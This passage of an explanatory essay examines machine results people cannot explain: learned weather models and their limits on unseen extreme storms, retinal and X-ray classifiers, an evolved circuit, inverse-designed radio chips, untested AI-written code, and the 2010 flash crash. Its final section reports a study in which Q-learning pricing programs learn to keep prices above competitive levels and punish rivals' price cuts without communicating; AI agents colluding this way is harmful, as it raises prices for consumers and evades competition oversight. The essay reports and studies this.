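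By planning workshops, OpenAI also concedes that people still have to understand the results after publication. Nine mathematicians had worked through the unit distance proof by the time OpenAI announced it in May. Giving each of October's 372 families nine readers of its own would take more than 3,300 people, so many of the results will probably go unread until somebody needs them.

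## Weather forecasts and eye scans: predictions that experts cannot explain

A reader can check a formal proof one step at a time, however long it is, but a learned weather model contains no argument to follow. It predicts tomorrow's weather from today's using millions of numbers, which a training program adjusted until the results matched past records. Nobody wrote a theory of the atmosphere into it. People rely on it because its forecasts usually come true, which anyone can check within days.

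### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A conventional forecast starts from equations for how air moves, warms, cools and carries water. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. The model uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud. No one could follow the whole calculation, but people chose every rule in it. To find out why the model predicts rain on Thursday, a meteorologist can trace the rain to a band of moist air, or remove a mountain range from the model and run the forecast again.

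A learned model replaces the equations with a single function, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write as

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, Δt is often 6 to 24 hours, and N is a neural network. For a ten-day forecast in steps of 24 hours, the computer applies N ten times, each time to the previous result. Developers train N on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a record that combines observations with a physics-based model. So the equations shaped the training data, though N does not contain them.

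Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. By one estimate, it would require 10³⁰ years of data.

### The European centre's two models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs both a physics-based model and an AI model. The AI model, AIFS, became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). A version that produces many forecasts at once, to show the range of possible outcomes, followed in July (Kocsis and Baran, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026).

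ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Its rain and snow forecasts give up to a day of extra warning. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones substantially better, but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF still considers the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail, because that model uses a 9 km grid and AIFS uses a 31 km one.

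AIFS also depends on the physics-based system for its starting point. That system combines the latest observations into an "analysis", a complete picture of the current atmosphere from which both models start. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced a major upgrade of the physics-based system, with a new treatment of oceans and sea ice (ECMWF, 2026). *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new analysis made the existing AIFS perform worse.

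The engineers knew what they had changed in the physics-based system, including how it represents snow on sea ice. But AIFS has no snow formula to edit, so they had to retrain it. They had five months of trial data from the upgraded physics-based system. A final round of training on that data alone worked poorly, while mixing it with older data worked better. Even so, when the team scored each version of AIFS against its own starting analysis, the retrained version's errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30% larger than the old version's had been before the upgrade. Against observations, the AI forecasts for the Arctic were still generally better than the physics-based ones. Chantry and colleagues expect more data from the upgraded system to help.

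### Disturbing the atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather, a model trained on ERA5, had learned any physics or only patterns that happened to keep its errors small. They disturbed the simulated air in one place and tracked how the effects spread. Effects take time to travel through the real atmosphere, but nothing in a neural network's training prevents it from changing the weather in Peru as soon as the air over Indonesia warms, and Hakim and Masanam expected that to happen.

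They started from the average weather of a season, x̄, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the model would move away from this average, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

If x(t) is x̄ and f is zero, the right-hand side equals x̄ and nothing changes, so any change must come from the disturbance. The researchers either altered the starting weather or used f to add a steady push, such as heating.

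In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure in a patch of air at middle latitudes but left the wind unchanged, a mismatch that rarely occurs in nature. According to physics, air should start to flow towards the low pressure, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. After one hour, the model had added a wind of about 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours, this wind was twice as strong and had turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the equator, where the rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.

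In another experiment, the researchers placed weak storms in the tropical Atlantic. Storms with pressure less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below normal did not grow, while stronger ones became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that had grown fast died away, as it should, because condensing water drives a hurricane. The remaining experiments, with steady heating in the tropics and a disturbance in the North Pacific jet stream, also gave realistic results.

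Hakim and Masanam chose the tests subjectively and did not run the same ones on a physics-based model, so they claim only that the results match theory in their general pattern. But the tests did give people some understanding of Pangu-Weather, because meteorologists could use ordinary theory to predict what it would do in conditions it was not trained on, much as a heating engineer can predict what water will do without tracking its molecules. Researchers have since studied the internal workings of such models as well. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (a 2025 paper on the model GraphCast) reports that altering an internal feature linked to tropical cyclones changed the forecast as physics would require.

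### A model that had never met a strong cyclone

Pangu-Weather's training data included hurricanes like the ones in that experiment. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a model handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an older model that takes relatively little compute to train.

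The lower the pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This removed a quarter of the data. To check that any failure was not due to having less data, they made another set by removing a random quarter but keeping all the strong storms. They trained five models on each of five sets (these two, the complete set and two others), then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

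In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Models trained on strong storms predicted this about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. Models without strong storms in their training data predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to a moderate Category 3. They made the same kind of mistake across the other storms. Removing training data at random did not cause this problem.

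Yet the models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. A weather service that compared them on these scores would have had no reason to avoid them. The forecast for Lee also gave no sign that it was wrong, because a Category 3 hurricane is plausible. Accuracy on past cases is good evidence of accuracy on similar cases, but someone has to know which cases are similar, and the scores do not show this. Only about five to seven Category 5 storms occur worldwide each year, so experience with the most dangerous weather also accumulates slowly.

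The researchers then removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. A model trained on strong Pacific storms but no strong Atlantic ones had some success forecasting the Atlantic ones. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure can be just as low, because different processes drive them.

They also checked a basic rule of physics. Well above the surface, the pull of low pressure at a cyclone's centre roughly balances two other effects:

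g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull, which depends on how steeply the height Z of a pressure surface rises with distance r from the centre (g is gravity). On the right, V²/r is the outward effect of air circling at speed V, and fV is the effect of the Earth's rotation. The wind can be calculated from the pressure pattern using this equation. The ERA5 storms fit it, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. So a model could forecast the strongest storms fairly well while getting the relation between their wind and pressure wrong. The models that failed were no worse in this respect, so their failure came from the lack of strong storms in their training data, not from the missing balance.

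### Newer models and stronger evidence

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. An average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km across, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, but a third AI model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found many storms of the same type in the training data that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They conclude that GraphCast and AIFS transferred what they had learned from those places, and they found no evidence that the two models had extrapolated from weaker storms, the ability that FourCastNet lacked. The decisive test would have been to retrain GraphCast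 or AIFS without the other storms, but they did not do this because of the cost.

At least one AI model can now predict the strength of cyclones well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as global weather data. Its five-day forecasts misplaced storms by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have begun to use it. Averaging its forecasts with those of existing models reduced their error in wind speed by 5 to 14%, so the older models still contribute something. These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, in which the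 model was missing the examples of strong storms it needed. They do not show how well WeatherNext Cyclones would predict a storm stronger than any on record.

WeatherNext Cyclones predicted cyclone strength well using a grid of about 28 km, although meteorologists had thought this required very fine detail near the cyclone's core. Its developers conclude that coarse data contain more information about strength than people had recognised, but this finding does not tell meteorologists what that information is.

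Other recent comparisons are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, a related model, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. FGN still underestimated peak winds, but its storms had a realistic relationship between strongest wind and lowest pressure, even though its training scored each variable separately. This is a looser test than the test of wind balance that FourCastNet failed. Earlier studies had found AI models lacking on record-breaking weather, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines how much such rankings depend on how the models are compared.

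The doubt about unseen extremes also matters beyond daily forecasting. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes in starting conditions that would have turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such imaginary storms for emergency planning and insurance. No one can check an imaginary storm against observations, so its users need some other reason to trust the model's version of it.

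### Why the forecasts work

Physics-based forecasts suffer from the butterfly effect. Tiny errors in small, fast motions grow quickly and spread to the large weather systems, so each improvement in the precision of the starting data extends the forecast by less than the one before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think learned models escape this because their training data leave out the small motions, so a model can learn how those motions usually affect large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of errors.

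In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, models trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Models trained on everything had errors about seven times as large, and small disturbances grew quickly. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days.

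Errors have more chances to build up in the one-hour version because the computer applies it 24 times a day, but the simplified system provides some evidence that this is not the only reason it does worse. With the fast variables missing, models generally still behaved like ordinary learned weather models, even at the shortest step. The explanation also accounts for why a model the researchers trained to run backwards could usefully reconstruct past weather for 6.5 days, even though running the equations of physics backwards makes small errors grow rapidly.

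The explanation, if right, is short enough to fit in a paragraph, and it came years after the models were built. It covers why the forecasts are accurate in general, so a forecaster who wants to know why AIFS predicts rain on Thursday needs a different explanation.

### Patterns in eyes and X-rays

In 2018 researchers reported that a neural network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2022 another group reported that networks could identify a patient's race from X-rays. Doctors do not ordinarily read either fact from such images. Researchers also lack a theory to check these results against, a problem that weather forecasters mostly avoid. Hakim and Masanam knew from theory how air should respond to a disturbance and could compare the model with it. No comparable theory predicts how retinas should differ between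 men and women, so researchers have to find possible differences themselves.

A network may also answer correctly without using anything about the body. If one hospital treats more women and has a different camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognising the camera. This matters to radiologists because a network that can recognise race might use it as a shortcut when diagnosing disease, and they could not see it doing so.

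### Three reasons for a missing explanation

Sometimes experts cannot explain a prediction because nobody has looked for the explanation. Before 2023 it was unclear whether Pangu-Weather had learned any physics, and the experiments that gave a partial answer were comparatively easy to set up. In other cases people have the explanation, but it is too long to take in. A physics-based forecast follows from known rules, and anyone can inspect any step, but there are far too many steps to read. In still other cases there may be no short explanation to find, as seems to be true of Thompson's table of chess endings.

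These situations look alike to a patient or a forecaster, but researchers can test which one they face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network correctly identifies a person's sex from 95 of 100 retinal photographs, where guessing would get 50. Someone proposes that it relies on the width of the blood vessels. If a simple rule based on width alone gets 90 right, it recovers 40 of the 45 correct answers that the network gained over guessing, so a short explanation probably exists and people only had to look for it. Researchers should then edit some photographs to change only the width. If the network's answers don't change, it must be using something else that tends to go with width.

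Suppose instead that the rule needs 2,000 measurements to get 90 right, and each adds a little accuracy. Then the explanation is known but long. An expert could justify any one measurement, but no doctor could keep them all in mind. Further work might still shorten the explanation.

The hardest case to recognise is when no proposed rule gets more than 60 right. Either no short explanation exists or people are measuring the wrong things. Researchers could train smaller and smaller networks on the same photographs. If a tiny network still gets 95 right, the pattern is compact, although it may not match any concept doctors have. If accuracy falls steadily as the networks shrink, the pattern is probably spread over many weak clues. Researchers could also show doctors thousands of photographs with the answers, as Schut and colleagues showed AlphaZero's moves to grandmasters, and then test the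 doctors on new photographs. If the doctors improve, the photographs contain something people can learn, even if the doctors cannot yet say what it is.

None of these tests can prove that a short explanation does not exist. Mathematicians have shown that no general method can find the shortest program that reproduces a given set of data, and a useful explanation may depend on a concept that nobody has invented yet. Still, a long, well-documented search that finds nothing is much better evidence than a developer's statement that the model is too complex to explain.

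## Circuits, chips and software designed by machines

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a computer program to design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit had only 32 working parts, but nobody could fully explain it, even after long and careful study. Engineers now use related methods to design the radio circuits in phones, and AI systems write software faster than anyone can read it. In all three cases, people rely heavily on tests.

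### An evolved circuit

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and put out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He provided no clock, which would have made the task easy for an engineer by giving the circuit a way to time the input. He allowed only 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts roughly a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

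A string of 1,800 zeros and ones set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from, which allowed about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. For the other 49, it favoured high-scoring strings as parents. It usually combined two parents to make each new string, then flipped two or three bits. It ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

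The score had to reward very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was high or low, had failed. The best of the first 50 circuits gave 5 volts whatever the input, and 220 generations later the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 2,550 the best circuit was separating the tones, with waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100 he could see no errors.

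To find which cells mattered, Thompson froze them at constant values one after another and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. Freezing one cell severely disrupted the circuit, although that cell's own output went nowhere. Two working connections did pass through it. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

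If so, the circuit might depend on the exact piece of silicon it had evolved on. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different circuit from the final generation was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker at 43°C and at 23.5°C. He planned to test later circuits during evolution on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit would have to work on all of them to score well.

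### How it told the time

Researchers later tried hard to explain the circuit. They found that it responded to how long its input stayed on in each cycle, which was half a millisecond at 1 kHz and a twentieth of a millisecond at 10 kHz. But all the circuit's feedback loops came to rest within tens of nanoseconds of the input switching on, and they stayed at rest until it switched off. The output was correct within 200 nanoseconds after that, so something had recorded the length of the pulse while the loops were at rest.

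Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse, and a detector the researchers built from two cells picked up no stray signals going round the loops. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost electric charge during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

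They did understand what happens after the pulse ends. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The timing of the signals between these parts is critical. The puzzling disconnected cells all lay on or beside the paths of those signals, so freezing them probably changed the delays slightly.

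This partial explanation helped the researchers judge whether the circuit would keep working over long periods, which their five-second tests could not settle. A circuit with feedback loops can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour. Although the researchers did not know how this circuit measured time, they could tell that trouble was unlikely to build up, because the circuit returns to the same resting state every time the input switches on, at least a thousand times a second.

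Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that two researchers, Bird and Layzell, also had difficulty understanding how their evolved oscillator circuits worked.

Thompson thought conventional circuits were easier to understand because people could not design them otherwise. To design his circuit on paper, someone would have had to calculate how every piece of metal and silicon interacted at every stage. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts they can understand separately and restricting how the parts affect one another. This makes the design work manageable, and it also helps other engineers understand the result. Thompson's program worked without these restrictions, which he saw as the advantage of his method because the program could use properties of the chip that a designer would have to ignore.

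### Radio chips that look like QR codes

A radio chip contains metal shapes that guide signals between its transistors, and a small change to a shape can greatly change the signals. An engineer usually starts from a familiar shape, simulates it, adjusts it and tries again, often for months. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead specifies how the metal should respond to signals and has a computer search for a shape that responds that way. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* expresses the target as scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others.

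Accurate simulations are too slow for a search through thousands of shapes. According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, the group trains an AI model on many simulations to predict how a new shape will behave. The search uses these predictions to pick promising layouts, which engineers then verify. Engineers still choose the circuit's overall architecture, though the group has also worked on automating that choice in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025).

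The Princeton group has built and measured such chips. Electronics For You reports that they matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, makes the stronger claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The weaker claim is safer because both accounts rely on the people who made the chips.

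Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, divided the metal area of an amplifier's output combiner into pixels and trained a neural network to predict how each pattern would behave. They searched the patterns with a genetic algorithm, the kind of procedure Thompson had used. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that, at frequencies from 1.9 to 2.5 GHz, converted 51 to 63% of the power it drew into radio signal at peak output and 48 to 54% at a quarter of that output.

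Layouts can be this hard to explain even when no neural network is involved. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi of the University of Southern California get similar-looking layouts without one, according to a university article, Gruet (2026), *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. Their program starts from a recognisable shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal one pixel at a time, across up to seven layers. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if the circuit improves. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. Chenna estimates that producing enough examples to train a neural network on such designs would take several decades.

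A commercial factory has made the USC chips, and some of the amplifiers reached more than 30% efficiency at the very high frequencies that car radar uses. "At this point, we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work," Chenna told Gruet. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said he could not explain it either.

The researchers could give a reason for every pixel that the program changed, because each change raised the score. But a pixel's effect depends on the others in place at the time, so a list of such reasons doesn't explain the finished pattern. No simulation could reproduce Thompson's circuit, whereas the physics of the USC patterns is understood, and a simulator can work out how they respond to any signal and how they would respond with one pixel missing. The designers lack a simpler description, in which one area stores energy, say, and another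 blocks unwanted frequencies. Weinberg's computer likewise tracked every molecule in a glass of water without revealing the turbulence.

### Checking a chip that nobody can explain

Engineers check such a chip by simulating the final layout, making sure it follows the factory's rules, then building and measuring it. They can learn nearly everything they need to know about the metal pattern from these measurements, because metal normally responds to signals in a very regular way. Doubling the incoming signal doubles the outgoing one, and two signals together produce the sum of what each would have produced alone. So an engineer who has measured the pattern at closely spaced frequencies across a range can calculate its response to any signal in that range, without knowing why the shape works. Transistors are less regular, so the complete amplifier also needs tests at different power levels.

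However, factories can't reproduce a shape perfectly. *K-TRAIL* (2026), which describes another method of generating layouts, illustrates how a small change in geometry can affect the response. So one good chip doesn't guarantee that the next will be as good. Engineers can simulate many slightly distorted versions before production and measure a sample afterwards. But if the chips turn out slightly wrong, engineers may not know which part of an unexplained pattern to adjust, whereas in a conventional design they would have a good idea where to start.

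Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a design they understand. *K-TRAIL* points out that different random starting points can lead to different layouts for the same target, so a strange-looking layout may not be the only one that works. The Princeton tool has one mode that produces highly unusual layouts for the best performance and another that produces more conventional ones. Electronics For You reports that the conventional layouts are easier to analyse, debug and validate, but does not say how much performance they give up. That figure would help an engineer decide whether the unusual layout was worth the extra work.

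### Searching for code

A computer can also search for a short program instead of a pattern of metal or a neural network. Suppose it needs a rule for the number of days in February, and the search rewards correct answers for the years 1901 to 2026. It might find this:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

Here `year % 4` is the remainder when the year is divided by 4. The rule gets all 126 years right, so further searching could not improve its accuracy on them. It will be wrong in 2100, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Someone who knows the calendar can see the mistake by reading one line. A neural network trained on the same years could make the same mistake, but it would have no line of code that shows the error.

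Testing the year 2100 would expose the error in either version, but the person most likely to think of that test already knows the rule about centuries. Choosing good tests takes some understanding of the task, even when nobody understands the program.

Readable code helps only if someone has time to read it. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to go through the million lines of FirstEnergy's alarm software. If an AI system wrote a program of that size every week, most of its code would go unread, however clear it was.

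### What tests can miss

Testing works especially well when an AI system translates an existing program into another programming language, because engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This can catch many translation errors without anyone reading the new code. It will not reveal mistakes carried over from the old program, because both versions will give the same wrong answer.

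Testing software checks only the inputs that someone tries. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers who measure a metal pattern at two nearby frequencies can usually estimate its response in between. They can't safely do the same with software, because a program can be right for every pair except one.

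Faults that depend on timing are harder still, because the same input may work a million times and then fail. According to GE, FirstEnergy's alarm software had run for more than three million hours without the fatal error appearing. Under a standard statistical rule, after n hours without a failure we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour, which here means less than one failure per million hours. GE later sent its fix to more than 100 utilities. A hundred systems running day and night add up to about 876,000 hours a year, so even this record was consistent with nearly one failure a year among them.

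The calculation also assumes that future hours will be like past ones. Years of perfect operation at 31°C would not have shown how Thompson's circuit behaved at 43°C. Somebody has to think of changing the temperature, or know enough about the circuit to predict what heat will do to it. Thompson was not surprised when it failed, because he knew that the circuit could measure time only against the physical behaviour of its own parts, which changes with temperature.

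When nobody can understand a component well enough, engineers can put a simpler safeguard around it. They might add a small circuit that detects a failure and resets the component to a safe state, and that circuit may be simple enough to verify formally. The safeguard has to be different from the component it protects, and FirstEnergy's backup server was not. A separate program could have sent a test alarm every minute and warned the operators if it did not arrive. This would have worked even if nobody knew about the fault in the alarm software.

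## Trading algorithms and AI agents: opacity that comes from interaction

Safeguards on individual components do little when every component works as designed and the problem comes from how they interact. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and recovered almost two-thirds of the loss before the market closed. Computers did much of the trading. Regulators later blamed one program for setting off this "flash crash". The program followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence, yet researchers were still publishing competing explanations of the crash six years later.

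### Twenty minutes in May

On 30 September 2010, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American share and futures markets respectively, published a joint report on the flash crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. Worries about European debt had unsettled the market since the morning of the crash. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had already fallen from nearly $6 billion early that day to $2.65 billion.

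At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. This time it used a program with one rule:

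contracts to sell now = 9% of the contracts everyone traded in the previous minute

The program set its sales at 9% of trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. This rule is sensible if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900. But if the firms that bought them quickly resell them to one another and the total rises to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no additional buyers want to keep them.

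High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell extremely fast, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at a time, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Other firms bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the matching shares to profit from the gap between the two prices, which spread the fall to the stock market. The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes.

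By 2:45:13 other buyers were so scarce that the high-frequency traders had begun passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Over the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and the orders waiting to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers came back during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

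A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that a person could check what was happening. These people could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A few firms went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and many others withdrew from the market completely.

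Some orders to sell at any price then met only placeholder bids, which firms post at absurd prices because they are required to quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

Each firm that paused was being prudent, but so many paused at once that hardly anyone was left to trade with. The exchange's five-second pause probably worked better because it stopped everyone in that market at the same time.

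### Six years of explanations

The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). On 24 May, their staff had still not identified the exact causes (FIA, *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting of joint Advisory Committee*, 2010). In September, the regulators attributed the crash to the fund's sale and other automated traders' reactions to it.

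CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, argued that its market had kept absorbing orders in an orderly way while the stock market was in crisis. It also pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. But the worst of the fall took less than five minutes, and only people willing to buy then could absorb the selling, so the order's share of the day's trading is a poor measure of whether it was too large.

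In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every completed E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, across more than 15,000 accounts. Among accounts that traded a lot but held few contracts, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. This group held at most about 4,000 contracts during the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The second-by-second relationship between the group's holdings and the price stayed the same when the market fell.

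Early slides for *The Flash Crash* conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They also cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of American retail advisers mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" for the day's volatility. These views can be reconciled. The high-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts just before the pause coincided with a large further fall in price, but they sold quickly every day. Someone who had studied their programs from 3 to 5 May could have described them correctly and still had no warning of their effect on the market on 6 May.

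The regulators had based part of their account on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent evidence. Other researchers disagreed even about how the fund sold its contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, thought the fund never placed orders designed to trade immediately, whereas two economists found that half of its orders were of that type.

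In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes sellers look more numerous than they are. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had mattered that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found such orders, because their data covered only orders that led to trades. Economists were still working on the subject in 2016, and the final version of the study cites several papers from that year.

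### Prices that nobody agreed on

The fund's program followed a fixed rule, but some programs learn from how their rivals behave. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which a few firms repeatedly set prices, each using a program that learned by trial and error through a simple method called Q-learning.

A Q-learning program keeps a table. For each situation (the prices that both firms charged yesterday, for example) and each price it could charge today, the table holds an estimate of the profit that will follow, now and later. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Then it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

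new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

Here α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ sets how much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's. For example, if α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, with an old estimate of £1,000, a profit today of £100 and a best estimate for tomorrow of £1,100, the new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 1,000 + 0.1 × (100 + 0.9 × 1,100) = 900 + 109 = £1,009.

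Nothing in this rule refers to an agreement, or even to a rival. A programmer can learn it in an afternoon and use the finished table to look up what the program will charge in any situation. But she can't tell from the rule how two such programs will affect each other. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes that the environment behaves in a fixed way, but here each program's environment includes another program that is also learning.

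An example with two petrol stations and invented profits illustrates what the algorithms might learn. Each station earns £100 a day if both charge a low price and £180 if both charge a high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns £250 and the other earns £40. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so stations that competed only once would both choose it. But suppose each station responds to a price cut with two days of low prices, then returns to the high price. A station that undercuts the other gains £70 on the first day but loses £80 on each of the next two, so it does better to keep its price high.

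Calvano and colleagues found that their programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. The programs kept prices high much as the petrol stations did, by punishing a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returning to the higher price. This also happened when the researchers changed the number of firms, gave them unequal costs or demand, and added several kinds of uncertainty.

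The punishment matters because high prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion. Two programs that had not yet learned that undercutting is profitable would also charge too much. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by forcing one program to cut its price and seeing whether the other retaliates. Competition authorities usually look for messages or an agreement between firms. They would find neither here, so they might need to run a similar test on the programs themselves.

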